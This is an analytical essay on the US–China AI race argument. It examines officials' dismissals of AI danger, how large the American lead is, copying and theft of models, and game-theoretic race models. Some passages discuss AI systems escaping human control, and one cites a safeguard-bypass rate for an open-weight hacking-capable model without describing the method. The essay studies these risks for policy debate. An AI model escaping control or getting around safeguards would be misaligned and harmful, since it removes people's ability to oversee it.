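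On 14 September, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that robots were not going to take over the world. Huang replied, "you saw through all of that", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. Huang also said that a former Anthropic employee had shown courage in going public with his fears, but that the panic created a false choice, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Share prices had slipped that morning because slower development could reduce demand for chips, so Huang had money at stake.

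| Speaker | Statement | Response | What he accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 21 May | The order could get in the way of the lead | Outweighing | Danger from hacking, in the June order |
| Bessent, early September | Nothing else matters if China pulls away | Outweighing | Nothing in that remark, though he had warned banks about Mythos |
| Trump, 13 September | "Negative forces" raise things that won't happen, and whoever wins AI wins | Discrediting the source, denial and outweighing | Some guardrails |
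| Johnson, 13 September | Losing the edge would threaten national security | Outweighing | Guardrails so that AI does not run away |
| Sacks, 13 September | The companies want rules that hobble rivals | Discrediting the source, without mentioning China | Companies may slow themselves down |
| Trump, 14 September | The danger is a hoax and only China is happy | Denial and discrediting the source | A strong president as guardrail |
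| Huang, 14 September | Trump saw through the warnings | Denial, without mentioning China | A critic's courage |
| Bessent, 3 October | Alarmism without solutions is not leadership | Discrediting the source, without mentioning China | Shared risks and a warning system |

None of these men used the futility argument, although it would have been the obvious reply to Amodei. Perhaps they avoided it because it is hard to reconcile with boasting about a large lead.

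### From outweighing to denial

The evidence of danger became stronger between May and September, since the July attack added to what testers already knew about models' hacking abilities. Yet Trump went from objecting to the drawbacks of a safety measure to calling the danger a hoax. If he had been following the evidence, his estimate of the danger should have risen.

The difference between the dangers raised in May and September doesn't excuse much. In May the danger was that criminals would use AI to hack, while in September Amodei was talking about AI systems acting on their own. Someone can believe in the first danger and not the second, but Trump also dismissed "all other things bad" in his post, and the attack on Hugging Face was a case of hacking.

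The remedy proposed in September, a slower pace for the whole industry, was also larger than the voluntary review proposed in May. In Campbell and Kay's experiments, people doubted a problem more when they disliked the solution, which would suggest more denial in September. Two episodes involving one politician cannot confirm that explanation, especially when the second came seven weeks before an election in which AI was an issue.

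It is even harder to show that China changed the decision in September than in May, because Trump gave two arguments against slowing down, and either would have been enough for him to refuse. He argued that the danger was a hoax, which would leave no reason to slow down with or without a rival. He also argued that whoever wins AI wins everything, in which case there may be no reason to slow down even if the danger is real.

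Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and still opposed a slowdown afterwards, arguing that strict rules could let China overtake the United States, according to Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*. He had made the same argument in May. His tone would soften further in the autumn, but over those two weeks he gave the companies the same answer even though his account of the danger had changed, at least for an evening. This suggests that his view of the danger did not determine his answer.

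## The race argument, premise by premise

When Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, he did not explain what the winner would gain or how a safety measure could lead a country to lose it. Others have tried to explain this. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought that China could still win and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this passage in *Against racing to AGI* as the essence of the view they oppose. Before arguing against that view, they reconstruct it in more detail than any official did in 2025 or 2026.

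### The argument in its defenders' terms

For an American official deciding whether to require a safety measure, the argument has four premises:

1. China is pursuing the same prize.
2. Safety measures cost meaningful time.
3. A lead would last and would matter greatly.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the danger that racing adds.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about the lead. AGI could automate most labour, including research, so the country that controlled it might pull far ahead in wealth and technology and turn both into military superiority. Coming second would be worth very little if the leader ended up with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of an advantage to achieve complete world domination.

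Defenders give two further reasons to think hurrying does less harm than it seems to. If well-controlled AI would cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay is a year without those benefits. Safety researchers may also learn most from the most capable models, in which case slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

If all four premises are true, they support the view that the risk of losing the race outweighs the danger shown by the evidence. China's aims and the time lost to safety measures determine how much a delay raises China's chance of coming first. The length and value of a lead determine how bad it is to come second. None of this is a reason to doubt the evidence, and judging the fourth premise requires an estimate of the added danger. Aschenbrenner himself took the danger seriously enough to want part of the American lead used for safety.

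### What China is trying to win

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). China's 2017 national plan sets a goal of leading the world in AI by the same year, so its wish to lead is not in doubt. The dispute is over whether China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it.

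Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, concluded in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He found no support for this story in Chinese public rhetoric or in the public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources.

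Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to other signs that nobody is yet racing to AGI. Governments invest relatively little in frontier models, researchers still move between countries, and companies give away the weights of many of their best models. A government that expected the first AGI to rule the world would hardly allow that. But it might let its companies release weights while they were behind and needed customers, and stop them once they were ahead.

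China's spending also appears to fall short of an all-out effort. Abiri cites $9.3 billion of private AI investment in China in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States, which also had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. But private investment is a poor measure of effort in a country where the state pays for so much, and China may have less computing capacity because of American export controls rather than lack of ambition.

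Some evidence points the other way. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and opposes the race argument, still says that the Chinese government keeps its oversight flexible so that developers can move fast, and that it warns against any international framework that might contain China's progress. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The evidence against an open crash programme is fairly good. It is weaker against a secret programme, which would leave few public traces, and much of it is more than a year old.

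The race argument can also hold if China has no plan for world domination. Commercial competition might lead a Chinese company that only wants to sell a better coding assistant to build AGI, and its government could then decide what to do with it. So how close Chinese companies are to AGI matters more than what Chinese officials say.

"When the chips are down" (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) examines the role of technology companies. Rendall and colleagues cite it among their sources on the race story and note that much of the lobbying comes from the industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The companies' interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their claims about China. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since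 it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### A race that starts because people believe in it

If China is not yet racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Chinese leaders might conclude that they must race to avoid being dominated, or that the United States would never agree to mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how much depends on this.

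The version that suits the race argument is the prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries end up with 2 points when they could have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs overstate the benefits of racing. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the prize is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 points whether or not it races. If China races, the United States gets 1 point for racing and 0 for restraint. So racing is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance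 that China will race regardless.

Restraint comes out ahead only if it makes China less likely to race. Let r be the probability that China races if the United States does, and s the probability that it races if the United States holds back. The expected payoffs are

racing: 3 − 2r

restraint: 3 − 3s

Restraint is better when the probability that China races if the US holds back (s) is less than two-thirds of the probability that it races if the US does (r). If China were certain to race in response to an American race, American restraint would have to bring the probability below 67%. With the payoffs that favor the race argument, restraint would have to bring it below 33%. These percentages are illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes. But the calculation shows that critics of racing need some evidence that China would respond to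 restraint, and the evidence that it is not racing now only partly meets that need.

### What safety measures cost in time

Abiri rejects what he confusingly calls the "Low Drag Assumption", the belief that rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race. He argues that well-designed rules often speed innovation up. British financial firms that tested products in a regulator's "sandbox" got approval 40% faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

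These examples show that good procedures are faster than bad ones, but not that review is fast enough for a race in which the lead is only months. On most estimates, a 9.9-month review would use up the whole American lead, however much faster it was than the old one. Abiri's other main example, that California's car emissions rules helped create the electric car industry, is about innovation over decades.

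His evidence about China is more relevant. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, though most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Chinese developers therefore have to wait for regulators too, which undermines the picture of careful Americans racing against unregulated rivals.

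The American reviews proposed in 2026 were short. The 30 days in the June order would take up about a third of a three-month lead or a seventh of a seven-month lead. The 90 days in the May draft would take up almost all of a three-month lead or over 40% of a seven-month lead. These figures are upper limits because the reviews are voluntary and developers can keep working during them. A later release would also delay any Chinese company that learns by copying the released model.

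The best reply to Abiri is that the costs of small rules add up. He concedes that they can, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. A supporter could have called any one of its rules cheap, but together they added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage or credit.

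Delays to AI do not accumulate from one model to the next if a rule holds back only the public release. But developers increasingly use each model to help build the next, so a rule that stopped them from using each new model internally for 30 days could delay them by 120 days over four generations. That is more than the smallest estimates of the American lead. What a rule stops a company from doing therefore matters more than how long each delay lasts.

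This premise is weak as an objection to the June order but much stronger against a six-month halt by American companies alone, which could use up most or all of the lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. The comparison is a rough guide to the American lead because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese.

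*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched a given open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The count goes up by one every day until a better open-weight model appears, and it was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a Chinese company reached that level about 52 days after an American one.

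Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, found in October that the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

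| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Models behind | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

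The figures come from different methods and models, so they do not show a lead shrinking steadily from eight months to three. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the public results may make trailing models look closer than they are. The paper's estimate of the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In hacking, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July, although open-weight models have become more capable.

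These measurements leave out much of what the race argument is about. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real American lead could be longer. A score also measures how well one copy of a model works, but a country with ten times the computing capacity can run many more copies. No benchmark measures how quickly an army or a factory puts a model to use.

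### Copying, theft and the length of a lead

American models have stayed in front, but their lead has not grown into the large, secure one that the race argument needs. Abiri reports that the best American model's lead in a popular ranking based on users' votes fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, despite the American advantage in money and chips. Catching up is generally cheaper than leading, because the follower already knows what works and computing gets cheaper.

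Followers can also learn directly from the leader's models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Observers disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on it. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that some people took the lull in major Chinese releases after Kimi K3 as proof of copying, because it came after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design. 佘 argues that the release of K3.1 Pro despite those defences refutes the claim that Chinese progress is all copying. The release counts against the strongest version of that claim, but Moonshot could have collected useful outputs earlier, or the defences could have failed.

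If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, the race argument would be weaker. A company that catches up by copying cannot easily take the lead, because it needs someone ahead of it to copy. If the American companies slowed down, it would have less to learn from and would slow down too. An official who says both that Chinese models are copies and that China will surge ahead during an American pause needs to explain how China would make that progress.

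Theft would shorten the lead further, because a rival that stole a model's weights could catch up at once if it had the skill and the chips to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, only the highest of which would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. Security rules may therefore protect the lead even if they take time to follow, so an official who cares about the race should want them.

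One trend could let American companies pull away. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might gain a clear technical advantage by continuously training their models on user feedback, which developers of downloadable models mostly don't receive. It also treats the long-term gap as more a question of economics than of ability, and warns against assuming that China is sure to catch up.

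### Could a short lead be decisive?

A lead of a few months could still matter greatly if it were enough to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons, and building a fleet of drones takes time even with a better model.

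The strongest answer is that AI could speed up its own development. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The leader might go from level 16 to level 30 before its rival got started. Measuring the lead in months would then be misleading, and current measurements would be a poor guide to its value. This possibility is harder to dismiss now than when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, because Amodei claimed in September that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

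They reply that a country gets a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of the AI that provides it. Very fast progress makes losing control more likely because it leaves less time to notice and fix problems. The rival might also attack or sabotage the leader's data centres when it saw what was happening. These points don't rule out a decisive advantage, but they make it less certain when progress is very fast, which is when the advantage would be largest.

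### Whether losing is worse than racing

The people who most fear a Chinese victory worry that an authoritarian government would use a decisive advantage to dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and control people more completely than any earlier dictatorship could. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, given how much superintelligence could do to coerce and manipulate people. They add that an American monopoly on the technology could help a would-be dictator in the United States. But the fear depends on the advantage being decisive. Otherwise, other countries could resist the winner together and catch up later.

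The United States could race and still lose, because only one country can win. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would also create risks of war and loss of control.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would encourage countries to automate military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack first. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race could also make a crisis there more dangerous.

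This part of the case is all theory and analogy, since no AI race has yet caused a war. Rendall and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war to stop a rival's apparently harmless computing project, and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such disbelief would make a preventive war less likely but also make leaders less careful about losing control of AI.

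A race makes loss of control more likely by leaving less time for safety research and making the two countries less willing to share what they learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that even solving the technical problem of keeping AI obedient would not be enough. Whoever controlled the system could still misuse it, a frightened rival could attack, rapid change could overwhelm institutions, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so.

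In a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Wang also told Trump in an advertisement that America must win the "AI War", so the warning did not come only from people who dislike competition with China.

Suppose racing would raise the probability of losing control by 10 percentage points and lower the probability of Chinese domination by 30. Racing would then be worthwhile only if Chinese domination were more than a third as bad as losing control. Someone who equates losing control with human extinction might find that comparison absurd, while someone who thinks permanent totalitarian rule is nearly as bad as extinction would choose to race. If racing lowered the probability of Chinese domination by only 5 points, it would have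 to be more than twice as bad as losing control, which few people believe if losing control means extinction. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether the United States should race if China were certain to race regardless, but they note that outcomes such as extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff in their game when both sides race would fall below the 0 points for losing, and restraint would be better even against a rival that was racing.

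### If China will build it anyway

Abiri reports that Washington used the futility argument against proposals for a global pause, saying that authoritarian competitors would ignore it. The argument is stronger against a pause meant to prevent loss of control than against one meant to prevent misuse. A careless Chinese company could cause loss of control after every American company had stopped, whereas a delay of even a few months can help defenders against misuse.

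The release of Claude Mythos shows that restraint can be useful even when China builds a similar model within months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 offered similarly strong hacking abilities to anyone who downloaded it, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in making its own caution look wise, but their account matches independent measurements of the gap fairly well.

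A head start helps defenders less if fixes for the flaws they find are slow to reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 per release.

For dangers that a head start cannot fix, the answer to the futility argument is an agreement with verification and enforcement. Verification would show each country whether the other was keeping its promises, and penalties such as severe sanctions would discourage violations. China's restraint would then depend on American restraint, contrary to the premise of the futility argument. Neither government would have to trust the other's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War despite their rivalry.

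They also concede that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement, which would have to be very strong if the prize for cheating were world domination. Verification would get harder with time, because better algorithms may eventually let developers build dangerous systems without the large data centres that inspectors could watch. Other countries would matter too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of them could have afforded to build a frontier model.

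Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead, with each country threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but could escalate into nuclear war, especially if AI companies became so hard to hack that sabotage would require missiles. The futility argument is therefore still strong against permanent American restraint without an agreement, but weak against a short delay or an attempt to negotiate.

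### The strongest and weakest premises

The best-supported premise is that China is pursuing the same goal as the United States, if that goal is leadership in AI. China has announced that aim, and its companies are months behind American ones. The evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence is weak. The claim that safety measures cause meaningful delay is true of a long American halt but doubtful for the short reviews that the White House considered.

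The worst-supported premise is that a lead would last. American companies have stayed months ahead, according to the measurements, but they haven't made that lead secure, and copying and theft both tend to shrink it. The easier it is for China to catch up, the less a lead is worth, yet supporters of the race argument often cite China's closeness as a reason to hurry. They can answer that even a short lead will be decisive once AI rapidly improves itself. If so, losing the race could be terrible, but that rapid improvement is also one of the main reasons to fear losing control of AI.

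The remaining question is whether losing the race would be worse than racing, which nobody can settle with current evidence. The answer depends on how much racing would reduce the chance of Chinese domination and how much it would raise the chance of war or loss of control. An official who defends racing therefore has to estimate the danger rather than dismiss it as a hoax.

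## Whether a lead pays for safety

Some people believe that the race with China is real and that AI is dangerous. They want a cautious country to stay ahead because a lead gives it time to work on safety. A country six months ahead can pause for five months to fix its systems and still be in front, while a country level with its rival would fall behind as soon as it paused. People who hold this view have no reason to discount evidence of danger, because the danger is why they want a lead.

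### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series in which he also wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. He thought a lead of a year or two would let the United States give up part of it to get safety right, for example by putting more work into alignment while AI was rapidly improving itself, but a lead of a month or two would not. He wanted AI laboratories to guard their secrets much better because a theft could wipe out the lead.

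Dario Amodei began 2026 with a similar worry. In an essay quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, he wrote that building AI carefully was "in genuine tension with the need for democratic nations to stay ahead". Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, but his view of China had not changed.

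Amodei thought slowing the growth of models' capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers gained "even an extra year or two" before those capabilities reached critical levels and used the time to work on alignment. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Much of his argument depends on this claim, because extra time improves safety only if researchers know how to use it.

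Amodei would protect the American lead partly by limiting the slowdown. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). To hold China back as well, he asked Washington not to sell it powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

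Amodei gave two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Chinese projects might run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but he thinks Amodei asserts the military claim more than he supports it. He also accuses Amodei of warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming it would obey Beijing. That seems unfair, because Amodei's first reason covers AI that escapes control and his second covers AI that stays obedient.

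A more serious problem is that the lead is too short for the slowdown he wants. Most measurements in 2026 put it at three to eight months. If American companies took an extra 12 months to reach a given level, they would still get there first only if Chinese companies were also delayed, by more than four months if the lead is eight months, or by more than nine if it is three. Chip controls, an agreement with Beijing or some other brake on Chinese progress would have to cause that delay.

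Sam Altman's statement that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" is a different kind of commitment, because it sets a minimum level of care regardless of the lead. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have a downside but thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Read literally, though, his statement is about pressure from other American companies and leaves open how much risk pressure from China might justify, which is the harder case. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries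 did not slow down.

### How Beijing heard the proposal

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, suggested Amodei wanted "to blunt China's AI advance".

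After American officials rejected a slowdown, Chinese commentators accused them, too, of wanting to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, writing for the state-run *Global Times*, quotes several experts who saw this motive in both the officials and the companies calling for a slowdown. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that officials wanted to preserve American supremacy and that companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. He predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

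None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and a state newspaper chooses which experts to quote. But Amodei does want cooperation and containment at the same time, as the complaint says. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". One can want both without being dishonest, since countries often negotiate with rivals they are trying to outdo. But China also needs a reason to agree. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. Washington can bargain with restrictions it might lift, but Beijing has little reason to sign if Washington means to keep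 them for ever.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute use a theoretical model to work out how much safety a lead allows. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

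A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The lead, Δ, is the difference between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its options are then worth

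overtaking: s − Δ

letting the leader win: s(1 − e)

The second amount is the probability that the leader succeeds, multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1

Armstrong and colleagues give this result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

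| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The model supports the basic idea that a lead leaves room for safety. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead is correct in the model only at an enmity of 1, where the follower would abandon all precautions to avoid losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can give up 0.4 in speed, twice its lead, because the follower also fears a disaster and will not take every risk to get past.

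### Why teams that believe the danger still skimp

Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, and none discounts the evidence. The leader would choose total safety if it had no rival, but with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it accepts a 60% chance of disaster because any more caution would let an even less careful team win.

A government or company that takes few precautions may therefore still accept the evidence of danger. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes executives who acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic even as they race to make it more powerful. They may be hypocrites, but under the model they could also be sincere. A better test of their beliefs is whether they would become more careful if a rival dropped out or agreed to slow down. Those who believe in the danger should, while those who have talked themselves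 out of believing in it would see no need.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, has described being in this position. In a September blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he expected AI to match his specialised programming work within six months or a year. He kept working on AI anyway, because other companies would develop their models "all the same" if he slacked off. He plainly had not discounted the harm, though he feared losing his career rather than a catastrophe. He is also only one employee, so his post is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

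### How hostile talk can use up a lead

Enmity matters as much as the lead in the formula. If enmity rises from 0.25 to 0.5 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's safety halves from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster triples.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation shows that only the follower's matters here, because the follower decides whether to overtake. If the United States is ahead, American talk of total victory is dangerous mainly because it could convince Chinese leaders that whoever wins AI wins everything, giving them more reason to take risks to prevent an American victory. Its effect on American opinion would matter in other ways, but it is not part of this calculation.

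This is a problem for Amodei's plan as well as for Trump's rhetoric. If chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would still be 0.4. The commerce ministry's reaction suggests that such controls cause resentment, though nobody has measured how much, and Chinese leaders may have assumed the worst about American intentions long before Amodei wrote. Liu's post is a small example of enmity toward a particular rival. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he argued for supplying it to everyone openly and cheaply.

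Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Their model leaves out the danger that the side that is behind stops racing and attacks. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could provoke such an attack.

### The nearest rival may be American

When more than two teams are racing, the lead that matters is the one over the team in second place. For the best American company, that team is usually another American company. The leader may be several months ahead of China, but it can't spend those months on safety if a domestic competitor is only weeks behind. The model therefore gives a good reason for the second step of Amodei's plan, coordination among companies in democracies, for which he wants an exemption from American antitrust law.

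More teams generally make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ/(en) is more than 1

With μ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can instead reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

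Knowing about capabilities can also raise the risk, an effect Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. With two teams and the same figures, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows any capabilities, 67% when capabilities are public, and 78% when each team knows only its own.

These are averages, however, and under the formulas a particular leader can be safer with the information than without it. In the two-team case, public knowledge makes the leader more careful if its lead is larger than half of μ and less careful if it is smaller. Official measurements of how far China is behind, such as CAISI's, could therefore encourage caution if the gap is wide and haste if it is narrow. The model does not establish whether a gap of several months counts as wide.

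### What players did in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on 43 sessions over four years of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The facilitators observed that races tended to be destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was also important, as one would expect if teams can steal a lead.

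These observations add to the mathematical model because the players could negotiate, change their minds and respond to a crisis, while the model's teams choose a safety level only once. But they are the facilitators' impressions, not the results of a controlled experiment. Players risk nothing real, and the designers decide how dangerous racing is when they write the rules. The game is better evidence of how people reason under competitive pressure than of how likely a real race is to end in disaster.

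### Uncertainty about the danger

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, and adjust their behaviour over time. The model also leaves out copying, so slowing the leader does not slow the follower, and it treats every precaution as a loss of speed, though some safety work makes a product better.

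The model's most important omission for the argument about China is uncertainty about the danger itself. Teams in the model know the probability of disaster at every safety level, so they have no evidence to collect, dispute or discount. A small change to the model shows why this matters. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8. Suppose the follower believes that any shortfall in safety is only 80% as likely to cause a disaster as it really is.

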